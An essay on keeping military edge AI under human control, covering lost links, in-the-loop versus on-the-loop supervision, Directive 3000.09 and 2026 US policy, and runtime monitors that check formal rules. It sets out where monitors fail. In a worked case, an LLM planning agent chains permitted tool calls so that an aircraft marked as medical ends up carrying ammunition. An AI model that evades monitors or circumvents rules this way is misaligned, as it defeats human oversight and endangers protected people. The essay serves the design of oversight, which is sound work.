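# Machine-checked rules and mandatory human escalation for AI on military edge systems

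## Edge systems, lost links and human judgement over force

Armed forces run AI on drones, aircraft, vehicles and ground stations, and much of this equipment has to keep working when it cannot reach headquarters. One proposal for keeping that AI within limits combines rules that a separate program can check, a requirement that the AI stop and ask a person before grave actions, and a record of every decision for later audit.

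In this proposal, a *node* is a single drone, aircraft, vehicle or ground station that runs AI on board. An *edge system* is a set of nodes that compute and act near the fighting, often with a weak link to headquarters or none. ("Edge" is a networking term for the outer rim of a network.) A *predicate* is a condition on the present state or the recorded past that a program can evaluate as true or false, such as "the drone is inside its assigned area". The *monitor* is a program, separate from the AI model, that evaluates the predicates before the node carries out an action. If the monitor blocks the action, the node takes a simple *fallback action* instead, such as holding, turning back or aborting. *Escalation* means holding an action and passing the decision to a person. A lost link affects escalation most, because the node can't reach that person.

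### What the nodes do and why they lose contact

The AI on a node does a series of jobs, from detecting objects to acting on them. A detector, usually a neural network, marks whatever resembles a truck, a boat or a person in camera or radar frames. Tracking software joins those marks across frames, so the node records one truck with a speed and a heading instead of several hundred separate sightings. A route planner picks a path around terrain and known air defences. Other software ranks what the node has found and recommends what to look at, or strike, next. Some nodes then act on the result themselves by turning to follow the truck, switching on a jammer or releasing a weapon. An error in one step can carry through to the later ones. If the detector misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, the tracker will still follow the bus accurately, and the ranking software may put it at the top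 of the list.

Much of the processing has to run on board because the link cannot carry the raw sensor data. A video stream needs millions of bits a second, while a message giving a truck's position and heading fits in a few hundred bits. On-board computing also lets the node keep working when the link fails.

The enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the frequency that the node receives. A closer jammer has an advantage because, in open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If headquarters transmits from 50 km away and a jammer of equal power is 5 km from the drone, the noise reaches the drone (50/5)² = 100 times as strong as the order. Narrow-beam antennas and rapid frequency changes reduce this advantage, but near the front the enemy is often closer to the drone than headquarters is. Jamming can also block only one direction of the link. It does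 most damage to the nearest receiver, which here is the drone's, so an operator may still receive the drone's video but be unable to order it to stop.

Sometimes the node's own side cuts the link. Every transmission gives the enemy a bearing on the transmitter, so a commander who wants a drone or vehicle to stay hidden may order it to send nothing. Planners at least know this kind of break is coming and can decide in advance what the node may do during it.

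Distance can also cut the link to headquarters. Most tactical radio links need something close to a line of sight, and over flat ground the limit is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. From a 10 m mast, headquarters can reach a drone flying at 100 m out to about 54 km, but a vehicle with its antenna 2 m off the ground only out to about 19 km. A hill in the way shortens both ranges. Satellite links reach past the horizon, but they add delay, and the enemy can jam them too. A question and its answer sent through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 km up, travel about 144,000 km in total, which takes about half a second.

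### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of military AI often refer to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but people use both phrases loosely. The difference is what the node does when the person does not respond. With a human in the loop, the node does not act, while with a human on the loop, it goes ahead once the time for a veto has passed.

The test applies to each action separately, because the same drone can have a person in the loop for firing and on the loop for changing course. The result can also change during an action. When an operator aims a homing missile at a ship, the missile will not launch without a command, but once launched it will fly on and hit the ship without further input. The operator is in the loop for choosing the target but may be neither in nor on the loop during the flight.

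When a link is lost, the supervisor goes silent without choosing to. If the person is in the loop and must approve each action, an enemy who jams the link disarms the weapon. If the person is on the loop and can only veto, jamming removes the veto and leaves the weapon running. A force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a military reason to move people from "in" to "on", even though the veto is least useful under those conditions. Designers can mix the two by keeping the person on the loop while regular signals show that the link is alive, and requiring the person's approval for any action once those signals stop. This keeps the veto meaningful, but it again lets an enemy disarm the weapon by jamming the link.

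Problems remain even when the link works. Four seconds is hardly enough time for a supervisor to exercise a veto, which is why there are proposals for a legal minimum decision time. Separate evidence addresses whether supervisors who do respond judge well.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. Its central provision requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the revision left this phrase unchanged. He regards it as a centrepiece of the US position in talks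 at the United Nations.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets, cue them to an operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that an operator has selected the individual target or the "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Judged by what happens when the operator stays silent, a semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop for the choice of target, and an operator-supervised weapon has a person on the loop.

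None of this depends on AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US definition covers decades-old weapons such as anti-radiation missiles, missile interception systems and even landmines, although the directive expressly excludes mines.

The 2023 text has no specific rule on lost communications. "Communications degradation" and "jamming" appear only in a list of possible causes of failure, alongside software errors and decoys, all of which fall under a general duty to make failures less likely and less harmful. The 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if communications degraded or were lost, it would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The present definition of a semi-autonomous weapon seems to replace that requirement only in part. It excludes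 weapons that attack unselected targets, but it depends on what a weapon "is intended to" do, whereas the old clause specified how the weapon had to behave in that situation.

The closest the current directive comes to a rule on lost links is a clause on engagements that go wrong. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Scharre notes that the 2012 version limited time but not area, and he takes the new wording to rule out fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Losing the link does not by itself trigger the clause, so a weapon that is out of contact but within its time and area still complies. A commander could make a live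 link one of the operational constraints, though the directive does not require this. Losing the link would then trigger the clause, and the weapon would have to terminate the engagement because it could not consult an operator.

Another change in 2023 makes this gap matter more. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds, including some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and platforms and target equipment rather than people. Scharre explains that the old text required such a weapon to be located with its own side's people, so that someone could physically shut it down. The new text drops that condition for networked defence and extends the exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In these cases, the operator may be able to supervise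 the weapon only through the link.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), a long-standing critic of the policy, objects to the waiver and doubts how much the review has done in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

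Human Rights Watch's more basic complaint is about the word "appropriate", since the directive does not say what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control" and replaced language about measures to "ensure" that weapons were robust with language about "sufficient confidence". The official who briefed civil society groups responded that people had been confused about how "control" differed from judgement. The Pentagon has been open about how permissive the policy is. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for it, told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon system and instead sets out requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023).

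A flexible standard is defensible because a crew facing a salvo of incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, and even Human Rights Watch allows that an exception for this kind of defence may be legitimate. But a monitor cannot evaluate "appropriate" as true or false until someone decides which actions need a person's approval, how recent the approval must be and what the node does without it. The directive leaves these decisions to the people who design and command the weapon.

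### US policy in December 2026

The Pentagon has changed documents related to the directive. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and reported on it in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". By the test of silence, that reads like a move from in the loop to on the loop, unless monitoring includes a duty to approve, which is unclear from the quoted words. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

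These passages are in a new chapter about the future, and elsewhere the same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the passages, since it describes the present and they describe plans. But the official's reply does not define which decisions count as critical, and a promise that commanders "remain in charge" does not specify what a weapon does when its commander cannot reach it. Reliability is also in dispute. Anthropic, which supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final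 decision to use force.

A national security presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed by late September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the public reference.

Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it content. Weapons would have to:

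- allow supervision by human operators, and give them a way to intervene or terminate;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- supply their controllers with adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The requirement to keep records of target selection is similar to the audit part of the proposal. The fail-safe requirement fits edge systems less well, because manual control of an uncrewed node needs a link that the node may have lost. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the final bill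 will keep these provisions.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field such systems in bulk. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, places the move in the context of the war in Ukraine, where by one estimate drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November: talks with Congress about the command's authorities by the end of December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new unified command must be authorised by statute, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate his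 existing authorities if Congress does not act.

According to MeriTalk, the two officials who run the project wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems grow and which get cut. How well a node that pauses for a human decision fares under that rule will depend on how the exercises score withheld shots.

Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has agreed on a definition this year. It largely follows the American one but adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They consider the definition too broad because a system built only to shoot down drones or missiles can also kill when debris falls on a town.

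### A drone, a vehicle and four rules

Take one pair of nodes as a running example. A surveillance drone flies at 50 metres per second and carries cameras but no weapon. It works with a ground vehicle that does carry one, and the drone's picture can guide the vehicle's fire. Both run AI on board, and both work under four rules:

- **R1:** stay inside the assigned area.
- **R2:** keep a set distance from listed protected sites, such as hospitals and schools.
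- **R3:** use no force without a fresh human authorisation.
- **R4:** do nothing beyond returning home once the lease has expired.

An *authorisation* is a person's signed permission for one named action, such as a single shot, and is valid for a short time. A *lease* is standing authority to operate, which expires unless headquarters renews it.

The speed matters because the drone cannot wait in one place. It covers 25 m in the half second that a question and answer take through a satellite, 500 m in ten seconds and 3 km in a minute. The vehicle can stop while somebody thinks, but the drone has to circle or turn back, and it needs room for that inside the area that R1 allows.

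R2 addresses a real danger. Bloomberg's report on the targeting doctrine mentions a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon is investigating it. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. R2 is a stricter version of this idea, and its effectiveness is limited by the quality of its list of sites.

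Directive 3000.09 only partly covers this drone and vehicle. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the drone by itself falls outside it. R3 makes the vehicle's weapon semi-autonomous as long as each authorisation names a particular target, so the weapon needs testing and a legal review but not approval from the three senior officials. R1 corresponds to the directive's clause on geographic area. R2 corresponds more loosely to the requirement that a weapon's design and use account for risks to non-targets, but this vehicle would not have to meet that requirement because it is checked in the senior review. Nothing in the directive corresponds to R4.

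Suppose that jamming cuts off both nodes just after the drone has found a rocket launcher inside the assigned area, and nobody has yet authorised a shot. The drone may follow the launcher as far as the boundary, but may not go closer to a clinic than the set distance. The vehicle may aim but not fire. If the jamming outlasts the lease, both nodes return home even if the launcher is still in view, and the launcher could fire on someone that night. A commander who finds that intolerable can sign an authorisation before the link is lost, if the target is already known, or can give up R3 and accept a weapon that fires when no human responds.

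## Turning military rules into conditions a machine can check

An officer who has orders to stay inside an assigned area knows roughly what the order is for, and can interpret it when something odd happens. A monitor has only the predicate that somebody wrote for it. Formally, if S is the set of all states that a node can be in, a predicate on states is a function

P : S → {true, false}

A state is the list of values that the monitor holds at one moment, such as the node's position and speed, the time, the weapon's aim point and the hour at which the lease expires. Some rules need more than this. Whether a person has authorised a particular shot is a fact about the past, so the monitor has to look it up in a record of events. If E* is the set of all finite records, a predicate on records is a function

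P : E* → {true, false}

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), adds that a program must be able to compute the function and that the function must be total, meaning it gives an answer for every input. This is a problem when a drone loses its position fix, because R1 must still evaluate to true or false. False is the cautious choice, although some formalisms add a third verdict for uncertain cases.

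### R1 and R2 as formulas

Let the assigned area in the running example be a rectangle 20 km from west to east and 10 km from south to north, with positions measured in kilometres from its south-west corner. For a node at (x, y), R1 is

0 ≤ x ≤ 20 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

R2 also needs a list L of protected sites and a set distance, here 1 km. If a site c lies at (c₁, c₂), R2 is

for every c in L: √((x − c₁)² + (y − c₂)²) ≥ 1

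When the vehicle asks to fire, the monitor checks R2 for both the aim point and the vehicle. Suppose the list holds a clinic at (12, 4) and a school at (4, 2), and consider the drone at two positions.

| State | Position | R1 | Distance to clinic | Distance to school | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 8) | true | 5.0 km | 7.8 km | true |
| B | (12.3, 4.4) | true | 0.5 km | 8.6 km | false |

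In state B the drone is well clear of the school, but one site within 1 km is enough to make R2 false. By then the drone has already broken the rule, so before the node carries out an action, the monitor has to evaluate the formula on the state the action would lead to.

Both formulas are ordinary. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same one as a standard example, which requires the distance between vehicle and obstacle to be at least some minimum at all future times. In a case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a program used a rule of this form to check the distance between a moving robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse as the robot worked.

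### What a monitor can enforce

R1 and R2 are *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation shows in a finite record. If the drone leaves the area at 14:05, the record up to 14:05 proves the violation, whatever the drone does afterwards. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone photographing the bridge. No finite record can show that this property was violated, because the drone might still take the picture later.

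Engineers use "safety" more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues point out that industrial safety requirements can include reaching a target state or settling into a stable one, so a contract's "safety requirement" may be a liveness property in this stricter sense.

The distinction matters because of a result that Schneider proved about monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees only the run in progress, so it must judge that run by itself, without comparing it with runs that might have happened instead. It cannot see the future either. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it even when a later step would have put matters right, because the program might halt before that step. A bad beginning must therefore count as bad however the run continues. And the monitor has to reject a bad run after some finite number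 of steps, or it never rejects it at all. Write G for the set of acceptable runs, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. The requirements then add up to

if σ is not in G, then for some i, no continuation of σ[..i] is in G

which is the formal definition of a safety property. A monitor that can only watch and stop enforces safety properties and nothing else.

A fallback action does little to change this. Schneider sees no material difference between stopping the program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. A monitor that can also insert or delay actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. But no monitor can guarantee that a drone will photograph the bridge, because the drone may run out of fuel first.

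The converse is false, because a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation shows in a finite record, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running. R4 would have the same problem if a commander rewrote it as "be home within 40 minutes of expiry". A monitor can refuse every action except the flight home once the lease has expired, but it could only report that the drone was late.

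Like the clock, an aircraft in flight keeps moving when the monitor stops the program that steers it. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the drone's turning radius is about 440 m, so a drone heading straight for the boundary has to start turning about that far from it. Basin and his co-authors (2012) refine Schneider's setting for cases like this by separating the actions a monitor can block from the events it can only observe. The monitor can block steering commands, but the drone's position a second from now depends mostly on commands the monitor has already allowed. A usable version of R1 therefore has to test whether the drone can still turn without leaving the area.

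Schneider's analysis also implies that separate monitors can handle R1 to R4 and together enforce all four rules, and that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces every weaker one. A designer who is unsure how strict a rule must be can therefore always choose a stricter one. Schneider notes that the stricter rule also stops harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs at all enforces every safety property.

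### Which rules translate

Areas, time windows, lists and permissions translate well into conditions a machine can check because a person has already made the judgement and recorded the result. For example, a staff officer has looked at the map, considered the neighbouring unit and drawn the boundary. The monitor then only has to run mechanical checks, such as comparing a clock with the time window, looking up an entry in a list, or verifying that the signature on a permission is genuine and still valid.

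Even these rules have a weak point in the link between the words in the formula and events in the world. Schneider discusses a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the predicate "send" covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. "Use no force" in R3 raises the same problem. It clearly covers the vehicle's gun and should presumably cover ramming, but it is less clear whether it covers the drone passing a target's position to another unit that will shoot. Somebody has to settle this before a monitor can check the rule.

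The main concepts of the law of war are hard to turn into conditions a machine can check. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can meet this test the day before an armoured column needs to cross it and fail it a week later, although the bridge hasn't changed. The Protocol also protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and a machine would have to infer that intention from the person's behaviour. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the anticipated advantage, but it gives no scale for measuring either.

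The legal protection of surrendering and wounded soldiers is hard to reduce to a visual test. A surrendering soldier may climb out of a trench with his arms raised and a rifle slung across his back. A system can easily compute "both hands above the shoulders" from a good image, but that test would include a man waving to his comrades and miss a wounded man lying still, whom the law protects too. If the designer adds "or lying still without a weapon in hand", the rule would then protect sleeping fighters, whom the law allows a force to attack. The soldier may also raise his arms after a person has authorised the shot, so the monitor would have to check the condition again at the moment of firing.

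A school in a former barracks might still have the long blocks, perimeter wall and parade ground visible from the air, and an old military database might still label it a barracks. If nobody has added the school to the list, the monitor will compute R2 correctly and find it true for a shot at a building full of children. If troops move into a listed school, the building may become a military objective, but R2 stays false for the shot until someone edits the list. The Protocol also favours protection, since in case of doubt it presumes that a school is not in military use, but unlike R2 it allows evidence to overcome that presumption.

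An ambulance is harder because it moves and its protected status can change twice in an afternoon. A list of coordinates can't cover it, so a rule would have to rely on recognising the emblem. If the crew uses it to carry ammunition to the front, it can lose its protection, but generally only after the other side has given a warning, allowed a reasonable time where appropriate, and seen the warning ignored. A machine can check from a record that somebody sent a warning and that ten minutes have passed. It is harder to check whether ten minutes was reasonable, whether the cargo was ammunition, and what the ambulance's status is once it unloads and goes back to collecting the wounded. The rule also depends on a sequence of events, so checking only the present state is not enough.

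### The argument that the law can be encoded

People who want to build the law of war into weapons argue roughly as follows:

- The law forbids certain attacks.
- Each prohibition comes down to conditions on the target, its surroundings and the expected effects.
- A node can find out whether those conditions hold, from its sensors and the intelligence it carries.
- A program can check the conditions before every shot and block the shot if one fails.
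- So a node with such a program stays within the law.

The dispute is over whether the law's prohibitions on attacks reduce to conditions that a program can check, and whether a node can establish that those conditions hold.

The best-known early attempt is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech prototyped in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within set limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It first checks the prohibitions, each written as a logical condition such as "target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark". If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack. If none does, it checks whether the rules of engagement create an obligation to attack, and suppresses the attack if they don't.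 If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and release point that does the least collateral damage.

The team tested the design in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings but probably kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

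Most of the difficulty lies in the condition "target discriminated". The designers assumed that perception software would eventually distinguish fighters from civilians accurately enough and report how certain it was. They represented proportionality as a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At the highest level of necessity, the table permitted even high collateral damage. They described the values as hypothetical, which is fair for a prototype, but all of the moral judgement is in the table, not in the logic around it. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concludes that no known governor could perform the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the architecture.

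Later models are more careful about the law. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, start from NATO's targeting procedure and place a separate module at each point where a commander would apply a legal test. For each possible attack, the system predicts the outcomes and their probabilities, gives each outcome a score for military advantage and a score for the welfare of civilians, and takes the probability-weighted average of each. Call these averages MA and Civ, where a higher Civ means less harm. The tests then work on the two numbers:

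- Where several targets offer the same MA, reject any for which an alternative has a higher Civ.
- Compare MA with Civ, using a coefficient p, to decide whether the attack is proportionate.
- Keep the attack with the highest product MA × Civ, so as to minimise harm for the advantage gained.

Further tests cover weapons treaties and the commander's own goals. The system ranks the options that pass according to their military advantage. Schneider's monitor cannot compare targets in this way, because the comparison depends on attacks that the node did not choose. The planning software therefore has to supply its full list of options, and a planner that leaves the less harmful option off the list will still pass the check.

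The proportionality test shows how a formalisation can go wrong. As printed, an attack passes if MA ≤ p × Civ. If p = 1 and two equally harmful attacks both have Civ = 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes and one with an advantage of 9 fails. This reverses the law, under which a greater advantage can justify more harm. The formula looks like a slip, and requiring MA × Civ to exceed some threshold would correct the direction and fit the minimisation test. But a monitor given the printed formula would reliably enforce the error. Schneider advises trying a formal policy on scenarios and comparing the results with the informal requirement, which is enough to catch this mistake.

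Zurek and colleagues explicitly assume that a function separating lawful targets from unlawful ones already exists. They see the key difficulty as scoring harm and advantage, which requires either a formula written by a designer or a learning system that imitates the scores human annotators gave to sample outcomes. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model of this kind. An experiment can show that the tests sort attacks as intended once the scores exist, but it does not provide the scores.

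### Open-textured terms

Legal philosophers call a term *open-textured* when its meaning is settled for ordinary cases but uncertain in unforeseen ones. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. "Excessive", "feasible" and "reasonable" are open-textured, arguably on purpose, because the drafters could not foresee every battle. The objection to encoding these terms is that a formula has to fix their meanings in advance, so the machine follows a rule that differs from the treaty's in exactly the cases nobody foresaw.

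Civilian traffic rules offer some evidence of how hard it is to formalise rules for a machine. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to formalise German rules on overtaking, one of which says that no following road user shall be "endangered". The researchers had to define the term precisely themselves, a step they called concretisation. The company Mobileye did something similar with the duty of "reasonable care", and critics complained that its version aims to avoid blame for accidents rather than to avoid accidents. Another team formalised the British Rules of the Air for an uncrewed aircraft, but covered only three short passages out of some 15,000 words. Military rules must also account for enemies who disguise themselves as civilians to get close, a problem that road rules don't have.

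Zurek and colleagues offer a partial answer to this objection. If an enemy command is meeting in a hotel, reasonable commanders may disagree about whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and the law accepts any judgement that a reasonable attacker could have made. Because the rule is open-textured in this way, a machine would only need to stay within that range, not find a single correct answer. But it would still have to identify the limits of the range, and commanders cannot state precisely the weights they use. They all prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but they disagree when the choice is between a museum with its art and a hotel with its guests.

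Uncertainty also makes the rules harder to encode. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty about a target as a fixed threshold. A predicate such as "probability of being a fighter ≥ 0.9" builds such a threshold into the weapon. Yet a commander might reasonably accept more doubt when a suspected launcher is about to fire on a town than when it is parked. The position paper *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) still treats how to combine uncertainty with the weighing of harm and advantage as a matter for discussion.

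### Rules that forbid without licensing

The strongest reply is to stop claiming that the predicates encode the law. A predicate can state a condition that an act must meet, so that the monitor refuses any act that fails it, but an act that passes may still be unlawful. R2 stops this vehicle from firing within 1 km of anything on a given list, without defining "protected object". A shot that passes R2 still needs a person's authorisation under R3, and that person must still ask whether the target is a military objective and whether the harm would be excessive. In the model of Zurek and colleagues, by contrast, an attack that passes every test becomes available for execution. Most of the objections above are to this far stronger claim.

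Proportionality can be handled similarly. A commander can judge a particular target in advance and set a ceiling, for example that no attack on it may go ahead if the estimate of civilian deaths exceeds two. The monitor only compares the estimate with the ceiling. An estimate within the ceiling does not mean the deaths are acceptable, and the commander can still refuse the attack.

I think this reply succeeds, but it has a price that is easy to miss.

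If a condition were necessary for an attack to be lawful, refusing attacks that fail it would never block a lawful one. But a machine can check few such conditions. The law does not forbid all fire within 1 km of a clinic, for example. To catch unlawful shots, the designer makes the rule stricter than the law, so it also refuses some lawful ones. A rule could avoid both kinds of error only by matching the law exactly, an aim this reply gave up. R2 makes both errors, since it refuses a lawful shot at a launcher 800 m from the clinic and allows an unlawful one at a school that is missing from the list.

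How much area the rule closes depends on the number of listed sites and the set distance. At 1 km, each site closes a circle of about 3.1 km², so the clinic and the school together close about 3% of the 200 km² area. Doubling the distance to 2 km quadruples the area of each circle and raises the share to almost 13%. With thirty sites, spaced so that their circles don't overlap, even the 1 km rule closes 47% of the area. The rule hardly affects the drone, because its camera can look into a circle from outside. The vehicle loses every target inside the circles, and an enemy who works out the rule will park launchers next to clinics. The law of war is meant to deny the enemy that advantage, since a protected site nearby does not make a launcher immune from attack.

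Rules that depend on recognition can block many lawful attacks. Suppose a detector flags 95 of every 100 people who are surrendering, and also 10 of every 100 fighters who are not. In 1,000 encounters, 20 of which are real surrenders, a rule that blocks every flagged shot would protect 19 people who are surrendering, miss one, and block 98 lawful attacks. Some forces would accept that trade-off, and others would switch the rule off.

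The law also imposes positive duties, which a monitor cannot enforce by refusing actions. Parties to a conflict must search for and collect the wounded, and attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. A node that never moves satisfies R1 to R3 as long as it is parked in a permitted spot, even if it carries out neither duty.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Navies have used rules of the licensing kind for decades. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, compresses the steps from detection to engagement into seconds. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, radar detects a threat, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, and operators select a weapon. Crews can also load *doctrine statements*, which pair conditions on a track with an automatic response. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals that is not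 specific to Aegis, describes the general practice as inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and tactical environments.

The Navy does not publish the statements, but an invented one shows the form: if a track is inbound, is moving faster than 300 metres per second, is below 50 metres and gives no friendly reply, engage it. Each condition is a numerical limit or a yes-or-no reading, and together they exclude an airliner, which cruises more slowly and at about 10 km. When the crew activates the statement, it is judging that the ship is in a fight where anything that meets these conditions is hostile, which the statement itself does not check.

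On land, the same method has much less information to use. Speed and altitude can't distinguish a truck carrying rockets from one carrying furniture, and the two may share a road. A doctrine statement for the ground vehicle would have to rely on a detector's classification of the truck's shape, in a place where civilians also drive trucks.

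## Rules about sequences of actions

A doctrine statement tests one track at one moment. R1 and R2 likewise test one action at a time. Such checks miss violations that build up over several permitted steps. R3, however, depends on an earlier event, the authorisation.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, work through a harder case. In a medical operations cell, an AI agent built on a large language model plans evacuation flights. The agent acts by calling tools, which are software functions such as "plan route" or "amend manifest". It makes four calls:

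1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft and gets it.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which the cell's rules allow for a protected flight.
3. It amends the manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free text now mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Checking each call separately would allow all four, and an aircraft marked as an ambulance would end up carrying ammunition over enemy territory.

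The first Additional Protocol (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*) bars medical aircraft from carrying non-medical cargo and forbids improper use of the emblem. Perfidy, a graver offence, also requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust. A monitor cannot establish intent, so in this design it blocks the crossing based on the objective facts alone.

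The encoded rule is looser than the treaty in two ways. It applies only beyond the front line, whereas the Protocol bans the cargo everywhere. The treaty also guarantees a medical aircraft's protection over enemy-held land only if the enemy agreed to the flight beforehand, and the case omits this condition. The condition would be easy to add because an agreement is a dated event that a monitor can look up, like the authorisation in R3.

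The agent is a staff planner that is plausible in the near term but has not been fielded, and it does not control a weapon. The method should also work for the AI on a node if the monitor receives each of the node's actions as a separate command.

### Where, when and what the text says

The method splits each clause of a policy into three parts, covering place, time and the meaning of text. Each part has its own monitor, and all three monitors read the same record of events.

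The "where" monitor works on a network of locations. Some are physical, such as landing zones and missile sites, with links measured in kilometres. Others are computers, and a link between two of them has length 1 if it crosses a boundary between groups that are not allowed to share data freely, and 0 otherwise. The same shortest-path calculation can then check whether a landing zone is too exposed to a missile site and whether a casualty's medical record could reach a computer that is not allowed to hold it. If the required distance is 4 km, the monitor rejects a landing zone 3 km from a threat over open ground but accepts one 2.5 km away because terrain masks it, whereas a simple distance check would wrongly reject the second one too.

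The "when" monitor looks for earlier events. Write ◆≤W p for "p happened within the last W". The rule for launching mission m is then roughly

launch(m) → ◆≤V clearance(m) and ◆≤V launch authority(m)

with a further condition that an urgent casualty must have been reported within the past hour. R3 has the same form. If t is the target and W is the time for which an authorisation stays valid, R3 is

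fire(t) → ◆≤W authorise(t)

Because t appears on both sides of the rule, authorisation to fire at one launcher does not permit a shot at another. Kekatos and colleagues do the same with medical records, so permission to share one casualty's record does not cover anyone else's.

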